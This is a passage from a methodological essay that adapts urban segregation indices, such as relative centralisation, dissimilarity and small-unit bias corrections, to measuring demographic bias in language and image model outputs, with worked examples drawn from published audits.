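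The pattern was never universal. Many European cities have rich centres, and France built much of its social housing on the outskirts. Schuetz and colleagues found that in 24 American metropolitan areas, using data from 2010 to 2014, incomes and the white share of residents still rose on average with distance from the centre. But in Atlanta income barely changed with distance, and in Washington it peaked both near the centre and further out.

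Researchers also disagreed about where the centre was. Most used the central business district. The U.S. Census Bureau considered this outdated, partly because the "transitional zones" that once formed around business districts should now form around newer centres too. It used the population centroid, the average location of all residents. Schuetz and colleagues used City Hall, which is easy to locate and rarely moves. In the four cities they checked, City Hall was inside the business district as local business leaders had defined it in 1982.

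### The two indices

Absolute centralisation compares a group's distribution around the centre with the distribution of land. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that the group tends to live close in. Relative centralisation compares the group with a second group instead:

relative centralisation = Σ X_{i−1}Y_i − Σ X_iY_{i−1}

Areas are ordered by distance from the centre, nearest first. X_i is the share of the first group living in area i or nearer the centre, and Y_i is the same share for the second group. The absolute index replaces Y_i with the share of land in those same areas.

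Suppose an auditor sorts a model's outputs about groups A and B into three bands by their distance from some centre.

| Band | Share of A | Share of B | A, cumulative | B, cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Far | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With B as the first group, the calculation is:

- first sum: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 1.00 = 0.68;
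- second sum: 0.50 × 0.60 + 1.00 × 0.90 = 1.20;
- relative centralisation of B: 0.68 − 1.20 = −0.52.

The near band adds nothing of its own to either sum, because no band lies inside it.

The result is easiest to interpret if we pair outputs at random, one about each group. The output about A is nearer the centre in 63 per cent of pairs and the output about B in 11 per cent, a difference of 52 points. In the other 26 per cent, both are in the same band. The Census Bureau describes the index as the share of the minority that would have to move to match the majority's centralisation. In this example that share is only 40 per cent, because moving 40 of every 100 outputs about B from the far band to the near one would make the two distributions identical.

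The absolute index doesn't work for model outputs because it needs land areas, and we can't tell which areas would be right for a set of biographies. B's absolute centralisation is −0.20 if the three bands count as equally large, but +0.09 if they are rings of equal width around a point, as on a map, because the outer rings then contain more land.

The relative index depends only on the order of the distances, so it doesn't change if an embedding model doubles them all. The choice of bands does affect it, and merging the middle and far bands changes the result from −0.52 to −0.40. The auditor can avoid choosing bands by ranking every output individually.

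### The default output as the centre

The natural centre is the default output, which a model produces when the prompt names no group. A group's distance from the centre is how much the output changes when the prompt names that group. For example, an auditor could request a biography of a doctor a hundred times, then a biography of a Latina doctor a hundred times, and measure how far each of the second set lies from the first set. As with clustering, the auditor should delete names, pronouns and group labels before computing embeddings. This use of the index is a proposal and does not come from a published audit.

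Default outputs also differ from one another, so a biography of a Latina doctor will lie some distance from them even if naming the group changed nothing. The auditor can allow for this by setting aside half of the default outputs and treating them as another group. If the biographies of Latina doctors are no further from the centre than the outputs set aside, their relative centralisation is about 0.

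A more serious weakness is that distance from the default doesn't show whether a group is above or below it. Suppose a model advises job applicants to ask for a salary of $100,000 when given no details about them, $110,000 when told they are men and $90,000 when told they are women. Both groups are $10,000 from the default, so relative centralisation is 0 despite the $20,000 gap between them.

### Research on marked and unmarked groups

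Linguists call a form "marked" when it has an added element, such as the -s in English plurals. They later applied the idea to people. American writers often mention a person's race only if the person isn't white, which makes white the unmarked group.

Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, used this idea to study GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They collected 2,700 descriptions of imaginary people from fifteen combinations of ethnicity and gender, then looked for words that were significantly more common for a marked group than for the unmarked ones. GPT-4 gave an Asian woman "almond-shaped eyes" and a "petite frame". Many of the distinguishing words were flattering, such as "strength" and "resilience" for Black women. But Cheng and colleagues chose white and man as the unmarked groups in advance, based on earlier research on web text, so their method measures distance from an assumed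 centre and can't show whether that centre is the model's default.

Lutz and colleagues repeated the analysis on newer open models in 2025 and found the same kinds of words. "Heritage" and "culture" marked people who weren't white, and "faith" marked Middle Eastern people. Such words were less common when the prompt signalled identity with a name or used an interview format, so a group's distance from the centre depends partly on how the auditor writes the prompt.

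Kotek, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, did include a default. They asked GPT-3.5 to suggest jobs for people described by race, sexuality, religion and gender. Some prompts left out some of these categories. Annotators marked whether each of 11,964 answers contained a stereotype, and the table gives the percentage that did.

| Category | Category not mentioned | Group named |
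|---|---|---|
| Race | 48.2 | white 49.4, Asian 53.6, Black 63.2, Latino 65.8 |
| Sexuality | 53.2 | straight 38.8, bisexual 61.0, gay 71.2 |
| Religion | 50.9 | non-religious 39.8, Muslim 58.0, Christian 65.3, Jewish 66.3 |
| Gender | 49.8 | trans man 51.3, man 54.6, woman 57.3, trans woman 67.3 |

(The rates in the second column are high because those prompts could still mention the other three categories.)

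The results fit the theory of markedness for race, where white is 1.2 points from the default and Latino 17.6, but they fit less well for the other categories. Straight people are further from the default than bisexual people because naming someone as straight made stereotypes less common. Trans men are the nearest of the four genders, but only because distance is measured by a single overall rate. That rate barely reflects the rise in stereotypes about sexuality, from 13.9 per cent of answers to 22.7 per cent, when the prompt named a trans man.

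In images, the default person is usually white, but the default gender varies between models. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 pictures with two commercial models, using four prompts such as "a person" and "someone". Software classified 96 per cent of the people from Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and 97 per cent of those from GPT Image 1.5 as white. Gemini drew women 94 per cent of the time, while GPT drew men 71 per cent. The figures for race may be somewhat high, since the software classified a fair number of Gemini's people with medium skin tones as white.

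Balestri also describes a 2023 study by Ghosh and Caliskan that comes closer to measuring centralisation. They compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" with its pictures of named groups. The pictures of "a person" were most similar to those of light-skinned Western men and least similar to those of nonbinary people and people from outside the West.

Another way to locate a model's default is to see whose opinions its answers match. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 open models rate the offensiveness, politeness or intimacy of short texts on a five-point scale, and compared the ratings with those of real people. When the prompt named no group, the models' ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated people. Models trained to follow instructions were on average 0.047 closer to white raters than to Black raters, on a similarity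 scale from 0 to 1. That is equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one point on the five-point scale.

Occhipinti and colleagues found no default gender, but this is only weak evidence against men being the default. The men and women in their data gave very similar ratings, so a model could hardly have matched one group much better than the other. The evidence for white as the default is fairly consistent across these studies, while the evidence for men as the default is much weaker, and Gemini's pictures contradict that idea.

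### The sign of the harm reverses

In American cities of the 1980s, a high centralisation score often indicated that a group was disadvantaged. In AI outputs, it usually means that the model treats the group as normal, while groups far from the centre are disadvantaged. For example, a user who asks for a story about a doctor from one of those groups may get a story about the character's heritage instead. The same applies to how the model treats users, for example when its default housing advice resembles the advice it gives white users. Reading a high score as a sign of disadvantage, as the sociologists did, will therefore identify the wrong group as disadvantaged.

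But reversing the sign isn't enough, because some distance from the default is justified. Occhipinti and colleagues also told the models to answer as a member of a particular group. The table shows how far this moved the instruction-following models' average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how far the group's real ratings were from the average of all raters.

| Group named | Offensiveness, real difference | Offensiveness, model's change | Politeness, real difference | Politeness, model's change |
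|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |

Black raters found the texts more offensive than average, so a model that gave its default ratings would misrepresent them. The models' ratings moved in the right direction but about 50 per cent too far. For women there was almost no real difference, yet the models' ratings rose by 0.039. An index of centralisation would count both changes only as distance from the centre.

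The default can also be wrong for everyone. Without a named group, the models rated politeness at 0.38 on average, while people rated it at 0.58. Naming a white rater raised the models' score by 0.051, but naming a Black rater raised it by only 0.003. The scores for Black raters were therefore nearer the default and further from any human group's opinion, so being central was again a disadvantage.

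### A model with several centres

The table also shows that a group's distance from the default depends on the topic. The Black profile is the furthest from the default on offensiveness and the nearest on politeness.

The wording of a request can change the model's default. GPT Image 1.5 drew men in 99 per cent of Balestri's pictures of "a human being", 64 per cent of those of "a person" and 28 per cent of those of "someone". A woman is therefore far from the default for "a human being" and close to it for "someone". The language of the request may matter too, but both studies used only English.

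One of the two ways geographers handle a city with several centres is to measure each neighbourhood's distance to the nearest one. When Schuetz and colleagues tried this, population density fell with distance in much the same way as before. A model's outputs should not be measured this way. A resident can use whichever centre is closest, but a story about a female engineer should be compared with the default story about an engineer, even if it is closer to the default story about a nurse.

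The other way is to calculate a separate index for each centre. *The centralization index* (2016) introduces a version that can be calculated around any point in a city, such as an attractive park or a waste incinerator, to show which group lives closer to it. These examples also show the problem of sign, since living closer is an advantage for the park but not for the incinerator. An auditor could likewise report relative centralisation for each topic and wording, and state whether the default in each case is a good answer.

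### The default or the average

The average of all the outputs about named groups is the counterpart of the Census Bureau's population centroid. Its advantage is that it does not depend on how a model responds to one vague word such as "someone". But using it can change which group is most central. On politeness, the average change for the three racial groups is +0.028. The Asian profile is closest to this average, and the white and Black profiles are about equally far from it, whereas the Black profile is closest to the default.

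The average also depends on how many outputs the auditor requests for each group. On offensiveness, with equal numbers for the three racial groups, the Asian profile is again the nearest to the average. If eight of every ten outputs are for the white profile, the average moves towards that profile, which becomes the nearest. A city's centroid also moves towards a large group, but the group's size is a fact about the city's population, whereas the auditor chooses each group's share of the outputs.

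The default doesn't have this problem, and users receive it when they don't mention a group. That makes it the better centre for measuring who a model treats as normal, provided the auditor tests several wordings. The average is more useful for checking the default. All five profiles in the table are rated higher on politeness than the default, which suggests that the default is unusual and that distance from it may have little to do with any particular group.

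## Whether the five dimensions stay distinct outside the city

Five indices are worth calculating only if they give an auditor more information than one or two would. Two dimensions are conceptually distinct if one can change while the other stays the same. They are empirically distinct if their indices don't rise and fall together across many real cases. Height and weight, for example, are conceptually distinct, but among growing children they are so closely linked that one is a fair guide to the other.

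The evidence for the five-way division comes from the 1988 factor analysis, in which twenty indices fell into five groups. But in the loadings that Sharp reprints, only 14 of the twenty load most strongly on the factor for their own dimension. The correlation ratio, an exposure index, loads mainly on evenness (0.71, against 0.36 on exposure). Delta, a concentration index, loads more strongly on centralisation (0.48) than on concentration (0.27). White's spatial proximity index, the recommended measure of clustering, loads about equally on clustering (0.57) and exposure (0.55).

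The choice of indices also helped produce the groups. Six of the twenty measure evenness, and three of those six are the same Atkinson index with different parameters, so those three will correlate with each other in almost any data.

Correlations between indices also depend on the place being measured. Oka and Wong (2014), in *Capturing the Two Dimensions of Residential Segregation at the Neighborhood Level*, calculated local versions of D for every census tract in two American cities. One index compared white residents with Black residents, and another compared white residents with everyone else. The two correlated at 0.98 or more in St. Louis, where 93 per cent of residents are Black or white, but at 0.72 in Chicago, where about 30 per cent of residents belong to other groups. The formulas were the same in both cities, so the difference came from the population.

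### Later tests on American cities

In the 1996 replication, Massey and colleagues computed the twenty indices from the 1990 census for three ethnic groups, first in 58 metropolitan areas and then in all 318. They again found several dimensions, but the recommended indices of concentration and clustering worked less well than they had in 1980. They considered replacements but kept the old indices for continuity. Continuity is a good reason for sociologists, who have decades of earlier scores to compare with, but it doesn't apply to AI audits.

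The U.S. Census Bureau cites work by Rima Wilkes and John Iceland as suggesting that the five-part structure still held in the 2000 census. *Death by Segregation* (Yang and Matthews, 2015) reports that Wilkes and Iceland also found that cities with high concentration and centralisation tended to be less segregated on the other three dimensions. That pattern would also fit a simpler structure with two groups of indices.

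Sharp found two factors when he compared Black and white residents across 330 metropolitan areas. With only two groups, the isolation and interaction indices always add up to 1, so he had to drop one of them for the analysis to run properly. His final analysis used 16 indices. One factor combined evenness, exposure and clustering, and the other combined concentration and centralisation. Together they explained 79 per cent of the variation in 1980, 80 per cent in 1990 and 82 per cent in 2000. Johnston and colleagues, who analysed three ethnic groups separately at each of three censuses, also found two "superdimensions", which they named separation and location.

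Sharp's decision to drop one index made a two-factor result more likely. He kept a factor only if its eigenvalue, the amount of variation it explains, was above 1, the amount for a single average index. With 17 indices, a third factor had an eigenvalue of 1.17 and was most strongly linked to the relative clustering index (0.76). Sharp removed that index because it loaded on no other factor, and the third eigenvalue then fell to 0.85. But an index that behaves differently from the rest may be the only one that measures a separate dimension well. Sharp's result is better evidence that most clustering indices follow exposure in American cities than that clustering itself does.

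### Proposals to reduce five to two

In *Measures of Spatial Segregation* (2004), Sean Reardon and David O'Sullivan argued on conceptual grounds for two dimensions, spatial exposure and spatial evenness, with clustering as the opposite of evenness. Sadahiro and Hong write in *Decomposition approach to the measurement of spatial segregation* (2013) that Reardon and O'Sullivan considered the distinction between evenness and clustering arbitrary.

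The line between evenness and clustering depends on the size of the areal units, as the city of sixteen neighbourhoods from the section on clustering shows. Suppose a geographer merges the neighbourhoods into four districts, each two neighbourhoods wide and two deep. Every district of the checkerboard city is then half Black and half white, so D falls from 1 to 0. In the divided city every district is still entirely Black or entirely white, so D stays at 1. D now distinguishes the two cities, which only a clustering index could do at the neighbourhood level.

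The same holds for the nursing and engineering recommendations in that section. D is 1 across the four occupations in both versions of the example. D across the two broader fields, health and engineering, is still 1 when each gender has a field to itself, but 0 when each gender has one occupation in each field. An auditor could therefore measure clustering without an embedding by calculating D at two levels of an official job classification. This is a proposal, and it wouldn't work for stories, which have no agreed hierarchy.

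According to Oka and Wong, Reardon and O'Sullivan also treated concentration and centralisation as subcategories of evenness. The formulas make this plausible, because delta, the concentration index, is D with land area in place of the second group, and relative centralisation, like D, compares the distributions of two groups.

Sadahiro and Hong found the argument persuasive but incomplete, because Reardon and O'Sullivan had not formally defined their two dimensions, proved that they were independent, or fully established the range of their indices. Sadahiro and Hong proposed a measure that splits into three parts, which reflect where groups are, how unequal their sizes are, and how few groups there are.

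Applied to AI outputs, their measure is the average chance that two personas drawn at random from the same occupation, with repeats allowed, belong to the same group. The table applies it to two earlier examples: the four occupations with equal numbers of women and men, and the minority that makes up 2 per cent of personas and appears in only five of ten occupations.

| | Total | Due to location | Due to unequal sizes | Due to having only two groups |
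|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men in four occupations | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Minority in five of ten occupations | 0.962 | 0.001 | 0.461 | 0.500 |

Sadahiro and Hong call the parts independent because each can change while the others stay the same. This makes the parts conceptually distinct, but they can still be correlated because their total can't exceed 1. Location can contribute at most 0.50 when the groups are equal in size, and at most 0.04 when one group is 2 per cent of the population.

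The proposals to reduce the five dimensions to two also group them differently. The table includes another proposal, which the geographers Lawrence Brown and Su-Yeul Chung made in 2006.

| Proposal | One dimension | The other dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Reardon and O'Sullivan | Evenness and clustering, with concentration and centralisation as subcategories | Exposure |
| Brown and Chung | Evenness and concentration | Exposure and clustering |
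| Sharp | Evenness, exposure and clustering | Concentration and centralisation |

The disagreement comes partly from two meanings of "distinct." Reardon and O'Sullivan asked which aspects of segregation differ in principle, while Sharp asked which indices moved separately in American cities. Evenness and exposure can differ in principle, because exposure depends on group size, but still rise and fall together in practice.

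### The case for keeping five

Cities can rank differently on each dimension, and a combined score would hide this. In *A comparative, multiscalar, and multidimensional study of residential segregation*, London's non-Western migrants are the most isolated of any in the seven capitals, but their concentration is relatively low because they live across large parts of the city. Rome and Berlin have low isolation but high dissimilarity, so averaging the two measures would make both cities look unremarkable. Seven cities are enough to show that the indices can diverge, but too few for a factor analysis.

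The study also bears on Reardon and O'Sullivan's argument about the size of units. It measures four of the dimensions at 101 scales, from squares 100 metres wide to areas with a radius of 10 kilometres. Madrid is among the most uneven of the cities at the smallest scale and the least uneven at the largest. In the outskirts of Amsterdam, clustering peaks at a radius of about 3.5 kilometres. Even if clustering is only evenness at a larger scale, one number can't describe both scales.

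Another reason to keep the dimensions separate is that they may have different consequences. Yang and Matthews calculated an index for each of the five dimensions and three pairs of ethnic groups in US counties, and compared the indices with death rates from 2004 to 2008. Evenness and exposure were more strongly related to mortality than the other three. These correlations don't establish that segregation caused the deaths, but if the measures were interchangeable, they should have been related to mortality to a similar degree. A similar study of AI outputs could test which index best predicts a consequence, such as how much readers change their beliefs about an occupation.

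### Simulated students

Heidari and colleagues' study of decision models is the closest published application of the scheme to AI. Using records of 649 students at two Portuguese secondary schools, they trained a linear regression, a decision tree and a small neural network to predict each student's final grade in Portuguese, from 0 to 20. Apart from gender, they kept only features that a student could change, such as study time.

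Students in the simulation could raise their predicted grades by copying others, which took effort. For a feature such as study time, effort was the share of students of their own gender they had to overtake in the ranking. Suppose a girl and a boy are each at the 40th percentile for their gender, and both want to copy a study time that is at the 60th percentile for girls and the 80th for boys. Her effort is 0.20 and his is 0.40. Each student copied whoever offered the largest gain after subtracting effort, or stayed the same if nobody offered a net gain.

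The students have many features, no ready-made neighbourhoods and no obvious distance between them. Heidari and colleagues therefore used "focal points" (sets of qualifications that at least one student had copied) as neighbourhoods, effort as distance and an above-average predicted grade as the city centre. To measure the effort between two students, they included all the features that could change, calculated the effort by the standards of each student's gender and used the larger figure.

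They measured evenness with an Atkinson index and clustering with the absolute clustering index, which is roughly the minority's share of the people near an average minority member.

Segregation could rise or fall after the students responded, depending on the model. Heidari and colleagues then added a fairness constraint to the linear regression, with female students as the protected group, and varied its strength. Evenness hardly changed at any strength. A weak constraint could greatly reduce clustering, but a stronger one could raise it above its initial level.

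They attribute the reversal to two opposing effects. If the constraint gives some girls a better predicted grade, those girls have less reason to change. But they also become role models, which encourages other girls to improve their qualifications.

The two indices may behave differently because evenness and clustering remain distinct outside the city, or because Heidari and colleagues calculated evenness over groups of students and clustering over individuals. The neighbourhoods may also have changed with the constraint, since the focal points depend on whom students copy, which depends on the predictions of each version of the model. Calculating both indices over the same fixed units would help to separate these explanations.

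The results also describe simulated students, not AI outputs. Heidari and colleagues recommend experiments with people to check their assumptions about behaviour. Even if those assumptions are right, the study can't show whether the dimensions would stay distinct in generated biographies or pictures.

### A factor analysis of model outputs

An auditor could test whether the five dimensions stay distinct in AI outputs by repeating the 1988 analysis with models and prompts in place of cities. In this proposed design, each case would combine one model, one set of prompts and one pair of groups, just as each 1988 case combined one metropolitan area and one pair of groups. The auditor would calculate several indices of each dimension for every case, then test which indices rise and fall together. Treatment and representation would need separate analyses because their output units mean different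 things.

Testing twenty models on ten sets of prompts would give 200 cases for each pair of groups. With twenty indices, that meets the rule of thumb Sharp cites of ten cases per index. But the ten cases from one model are not fully independent, and models from the same developer may also behave alike, so adding models would be better than adding prompts.

Group size is one of several ordinary features of an audit that could decide the result in advance. Audits of treatment often submit equal numbers of cases for women and men. Isolation then can't vary much independently of D. It must lie between 0.52 and 0.60 when D is 0.2, and between 0.82 and 0.90 when D is 0.8, so the two indices would almost certainly load on the same factor. Exposure can form its own factor only if group sizes vary, as they do when the model chooses whom to portray.

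Embeddings could have a similar effect on the three spatial dimensions. If an embedding model placed all texts about women too close together, women's portrayals would look narrower, which raises concentration, and the texts would look more clustered by gender. To detect this, the auditor could calculate every index with two unrelated embedding models. If concentration measured with one still correlates with clustering measured with the other, a quirk of a single model can't explain the correlation.

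Chance inflates several indices at once when a case has few outputs, so mixing small and large cases could create a factor that reflects only sample size. The auditor should collect the same number of outputs for every case and subtract the average score obtained after randomly shuffling the group labels. *Patterns of residential segregation* (2015) similarly defines segregation in cities as any significant departure from a random pattern, and treats the dimensions as different kinds of departure.

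Existing studies suggest that at least one relationship between the dimensions could be different in AI outputs. Sharp found that concentration and centralisation rose together in American cities. Much of that link is probably historical, because minority residents of the old city centres lived in densely built areas and so occupied little land.

In AI outputs, concentration and centralisation may be negatively correlated. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's texts about ethnic minorities were more alike than its texts about white Americans, which suggests that minorities were more concentrated. In the studies of default outputs, white people were usually nearest the default, so minorities were less centralised. These findings come from different models and tasks, so they don't establish the correlation. If it held across many models, the two dimensions would still load on one factor,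 but with opposite signs.

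## Fixed areas: what stands in for a neighbourhood

A segregation score changes when a researcher redraws the boundaries of the areal units, even if nobody moves house. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. *Problems of Scale and Zoning*, a reference entry from the university consortium UCGIS, attributes it to the choice of scale (the number and size of the units) and zoning (where their boundaries run).

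Both affect the four-occupation example, in which D is 0.60. An auditor could merge the occupations into two pairs in three ways, and each gives a different D.

| Output units | Women in each unit | D | Entropy index | Entropy index lost in merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate occupations | 90%, 70%, 30%, 10% | 0.60 | 0.325 | 0 |
| Nurses with teachers, doctors with engineers | 80%, 20% | 0.60 | 0.278 | 0.047 |
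| Nurses with doctors, teachers with engineers | 60%, 40% | 0.20 | 0.029 | 0.296 |
| Nurses with engineers, teachers with doctors | 50%, 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.325 |

D ignores the signs of the gaps between women's share and men's share. The signed gaps are +0.40 for nurses, +0.20 for teachers, −0.20 for doctors and −0.40 for engineers. When an auditor merges two occupations, gaps with the same sign add up and gaps with opposite signs offset each other, so merging can lower D but can't raise it.

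Gupta, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial Dimensions of Algorithmic Transparency*, proved that D falls or stays level as nested census units get larger. The drop varies between cities, so their rankings change. Tallahassee, Florida, ranked 14th in the United States for segregation of wealthy households when measured by census tract, but 92nd by block group, a smaller unit. City leaders had disputed an earlier report, based on tracts and a broader measure, that called Tallahassee the country's most economically segregated metropolitan area.

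Results for single places can be even less stable. Wildfang (2025), in *The MAUP Effect*, placed 10,000 imaginary households at random in Hamburg and divided the city into units in ten ways. For 38 per cent of the households, the choice of units determined whether foreigners appeared over- or underrepresented in the surrounding area. A distance-adjusted version of D for the whole city varied much less. An auditor should probably treat claims about a single occupation with similar caution.

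The last two columns of the table show one way to track what merging hides. *Measuring Diversity and Segregation with Convex Functions* (Chodrow, 2026) explains that entropy-based segregation splits exactly into a part between the merged units and a part within them. Pairing nurses with teachers leaves D at 0.60, but the entropy index falls slightly because the pairing removes the difference between 90 and 70 per cent. If an auditor reports both parts, readers can see how much the result depends on the grouping.

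Chodrow also describes smoothing, which blends each area's population with those of nearby areas. Wider smoothing makes the boundaries matter less but lowers the measured segregation. Smoothing model outputs would also require a measure of distance between occupations, which would usually come from an embedding model.

### Choosing the occupations and their weights

The problem is worse for model outputs than for cities. Census tracts exist before a study begins, and a researcher can merge them but can't decide how many people live in them. An auditor chooses which occupations to include, how to word the prompts and how many outputs to request, and so decides what the units are and how much each one counts.

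The choice of occupations can change D substantially even when the labour market is the same. The image audit *Newer Is Not Fairer*, by Shesh Gupta and Nik Brown, covers 20 occupations, ten classed as historically male and ten as historically female, and lists women's share of the US workforce in each. If every occupation counts equally, D for these real workers is 0.62. It would be 0.41 if an auditor kept only the five most balanced occupations from each group, and 0.83 for the other ten. (All three values are calculated from the published shares.)

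Gupta and Brown had good reason to include occupations dominated by one gender, since they wanted to test stereotypes in both directions. But choosing occupations for their gender composition is like measuring a city's segregation only in the neighbourhoods best known for it.

D also depends on how many outputs the auditor requests for each occupation, even if the model and women's share of each occupation stay the same. If the auditor in the four-occupation example requests 300 nurses and 300 engineers but still 100 teachers and 100 doctors, D rises from 0.60 to 0.70. With 300 teachers and 300 doctors but still 100 nurses and 100 engineers, D falls to 0.50.

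Labour economists have the same difficulty when they compare countries. Kujundzic and Pieters (2025), in *Consistent Segregation Metrics*, describe two imaginary labour markets, each with two occupations. The odds ratio, which measures how strongly gender and occupation are linked, is 0.07 in both, but D is 0.56 in one and 0.33 in the other because the markets differ in the sizes of the occupations and in the numbers of women and men.

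Researchers have long tried to remove such differences. Kujundzic and Pieters recount that in 1965 Gibbs compared the occupations of Black and white men across US states by treating every occupation as if it had 1,000 workers, while keeping its racial mix. An auditor who requests the same number of outputs for every occupation does much the same thing, perhaps without thinking of it as a choice. In 1975 Fuchs instead fixed each occupation's size at its 1960 value. An auditor can do the equivalent by weighting occupations by their share of the workforce, which suits a comparison with labour statistics better. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's hiring audit took its weights from the ads on an Indian job portal, so they reflect real vacancies, but only those on that portal.

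Kujundzic and Pieters propose a more thorough adjustment. They sort occupations into mostly female and mostly male, then repeatedly rescale the rows and columns of the resulting table until the totals match a chosen standard. This leaves the odds ratio unchanged. If the standard is equal numbers of women and men and two occupations of equal size, D becomes 0.58 in both imaginary labour markets. An auditor could use the method to compare two audits that requested different numbers of outputs, but it can't correct for occupations that one audit left out.

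### A published prompt set as a census

A possible reply is that a fixed, published set of prompts could serve as a census. If all auditors used the same occupations, wordings and numbers of outputs, they couldn't adjust the units after seeing the results, and a difference in units couldn't explain a difference between two models' scores. Gupta and Brown did this on a small scale when they gave four versions of Stable Diffusion the same prompts with the same 20 random seeds and published their configurations.

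Tracts aren't perfect units either. Chodrow notes that boundaries in census data are often arbitrary for the purpose of analysis. Sociologists have still learned a good deal from tracts, partly because everyone uses the same ones.

The reply is convincing for comparisons between versions of a model, but less so for a single score taken on its own. Another reasonable set of occupations might give 0.41 where the first gave 0.83. An auditor can reduce this problem by calculating D for the benchmark with the same occupations and weights, and publishing it beside the model's score. The ranking of models might still depend on the prompt set, as Tallahassee's rank depended on the size of the areas.

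Tracts also cover every resident of a city, whereas no prompt set covers everything that users might request. An outside auditor without records of real requests can't tell how representative a set is. Developers could also train a model to give balanced answers to the published prompts without changing its other answers. Keeping some prompts secret would make this harder, but outsiders then couldn't check the whole set.

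Wildfang doubts that any technical method will solve the problem of units and argues that researchers should justify their choice of units by the process they want to study. School catchment areas, for example, suit a study of how segregation affects pupils. By the same reasoning, an auditor worried about hiring should use vacancies as output units, and one worried about what children learn from pictures of careers should use the requests children are likely to make.

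### Where one output unit ends

Even with a fixed list of occupations, it isn't obvious whether "a headshot of a judge" and "a professional photograph of a judge at work" belong to the same unit. Gupta and Brown used five such wordings for each of 20 occupations and generated 20 pictures per wording with each of four versions of Stable Diffusion, 8,000 in all. The standard deviation of men's share across the wordings, averaged over the occupations, was 9.6 percentage points in version 1.5, 12.0 in both version 2.1 and SDXL, and 13.3 in version 3 Medium.

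Some of that rise may be noise, as the section on exposure explained. But 13.3 points is more than the roughly 11 that chance alone can produce, which suggests that wording affects the newest of the four versions.

Historically female occupations were more sensitive to wording than historically male ones. Gupta and Brown suggest that the models have learned less stable representations of the historically female roles, but chance is a simpler explanation. The generators drew nearly all programmers and construction workers as men, while many of the historically female occupations were closer to an even split. Chance alone gives the measured share of men a standard deviation of about 4 points when the true share is 97 per cent, compared with 11 when it is 50 per cent.

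Counting each wording as a separate unit would give 100 units instead of 20. D could not fall as a result, and part of any increase would come from having fewer pictures in each unit. It seems better to pool the wordings when calculating D and to report separately how much the results vary between them. Gupta and Brown advise testing at least three to five wordings.

Gupta and Brown's prompt for "cleaner" shows a harder problem, because the word covers two American occupations. Women are about 29 per cent of janitors and building cleaners but about 89 per cent of maids and housekeeping cleaners. Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46 per cent as their benchmark and warned that it was uncertain.

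Women made up between 8 and 20 per cent of the generated cleaners, depending on the version. That is 9 to 21 points too low if the pictures show janitors, or 69 to 81 points too low if they show maids. Women are underrepresented either way, but the size of the bias depends on which job the pictures show, and the prompt doesn't specify the job.

Merging the two jobs also hides the segregation between them. If 46 per cent is the correct average, roughly seven in ten cleaners are janitors, and D between women and men is about 0.49 across the two jobs but 0 when "cleaner" is a single unit. "Scientist" has the same problem because it combines physicists (about 20 per cent women) with psychologists (about 75 per cent women).

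The classification of cleaners also affects one of the audit's main results. Gupta and Brown report that men appeared in 57.6 per cent of the pictures for historically female occupations. They included cleaners in that group, although most cleaners are men by their own benchmark. Without cleaners, the figure would be about 54 per cent (calculated from the published results).

An auditor could replace "cleaner" with "hotel housekeeper" and "office janitor". This would make the benchmark clearer, but people may be more likely to type "cleaner", so the audit might describe less common requests. Dividing "family" into smaller themes when measuring concentration raises a similar problem, but for jobs, official classifications give auditors an agreed place to stop dividing.

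### Scores that come from chance

Dividing outputs into smaller units also raises D by chance. D'Haultfœuille and Rathelot (2017) call this small-unit bias. Even if every firm hires from a minority with the same probability, the minority's share will differ between firms because each has a limited number of workers, and those differences count as segregation in D.

The same thing happens if an unbiased model assigns gender by a fair coin toss. With 10 outputs per occupation, the expected number of women is 5, and the actual number differs from 5 by about 1.2 on average. Over many occupations, D is roughly this average difference divided by the expected number, or 0.25. With 100 outputs per occupation, the average difference is about 4 out of 50, so D is 0.08.

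The sociologist Christopher Winship published a useful approximation in 1977:

expected D ≈ 1/√(2πtPQ)

Here t is the number of outputs per unit, and P and Q are the two groups' shares of all outputs. The expected D rises as t falls, and also as the groups become less equal in size. For a minority of 2 per cent scattered at random, D is about 0.27 even with 100 outputs per occupation. (The approximation gives 0.28, because it is less accurate for rare groups.)

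In the audit of Stable Diffusion, version 1.5 drew men in 77 per cent of its pictures. If it had drawn men at random at that rate for every prompt, D would be about 0.09 with occupations as the units and about 0.2 with each wording as a separate unit.

The bias doesn't cancel out when an auditor compares two models, because it is larger for less segregated outputs. Suppose a second model has many occupations, with women making up 90 per cent of outputs in a quarter of them and 70, 30 and 10 per cent in the other quarters, as in the four-occupation example. Its true D is 0.60. With 10 outputs per occupation, its measured D averages 0.61, so chance adds only 0.01, compared with 0.25 for the coin toss. The true difference between the two models is 0.60, but the measured difference averages less than 0.40.

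This is because errors in the second model mostly offset one another. An occupation that is 90 per cent female may produce eight women in one sample and ten in another, and both are well above half. Chance raises D only when a sample falls on the opposite side of the overall average from the occupation's true share.

Nanni (2022), in *Essays on the Sociological Analysis of Segregation and Natural Language*, found the same pattern in simulations with occupations as the units. The bias was greatest when the sample and the minority were both small and true segregation was low. In the worst case, D was too high by about 0.55 on average.

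### Correcting for chance

Sociologists and economists have developed several corrections. Carrington and Troske (1997), in *On Measuring Segregation in Samples with Small Units*, changed the zero point, so that the index measures distance from random allocation instead of from perfect evenness. The corrected index is

(D − expected D)/(1 − expected D)

An auditor can find the expected D by shuffling the group labels among all the outputs a thousand times, keeping the number of outputs in each occupation the same, and averaging the resulting values of D. This also works when occupations have different numbers of outputs, in which case a simple formula may be inaccurate.

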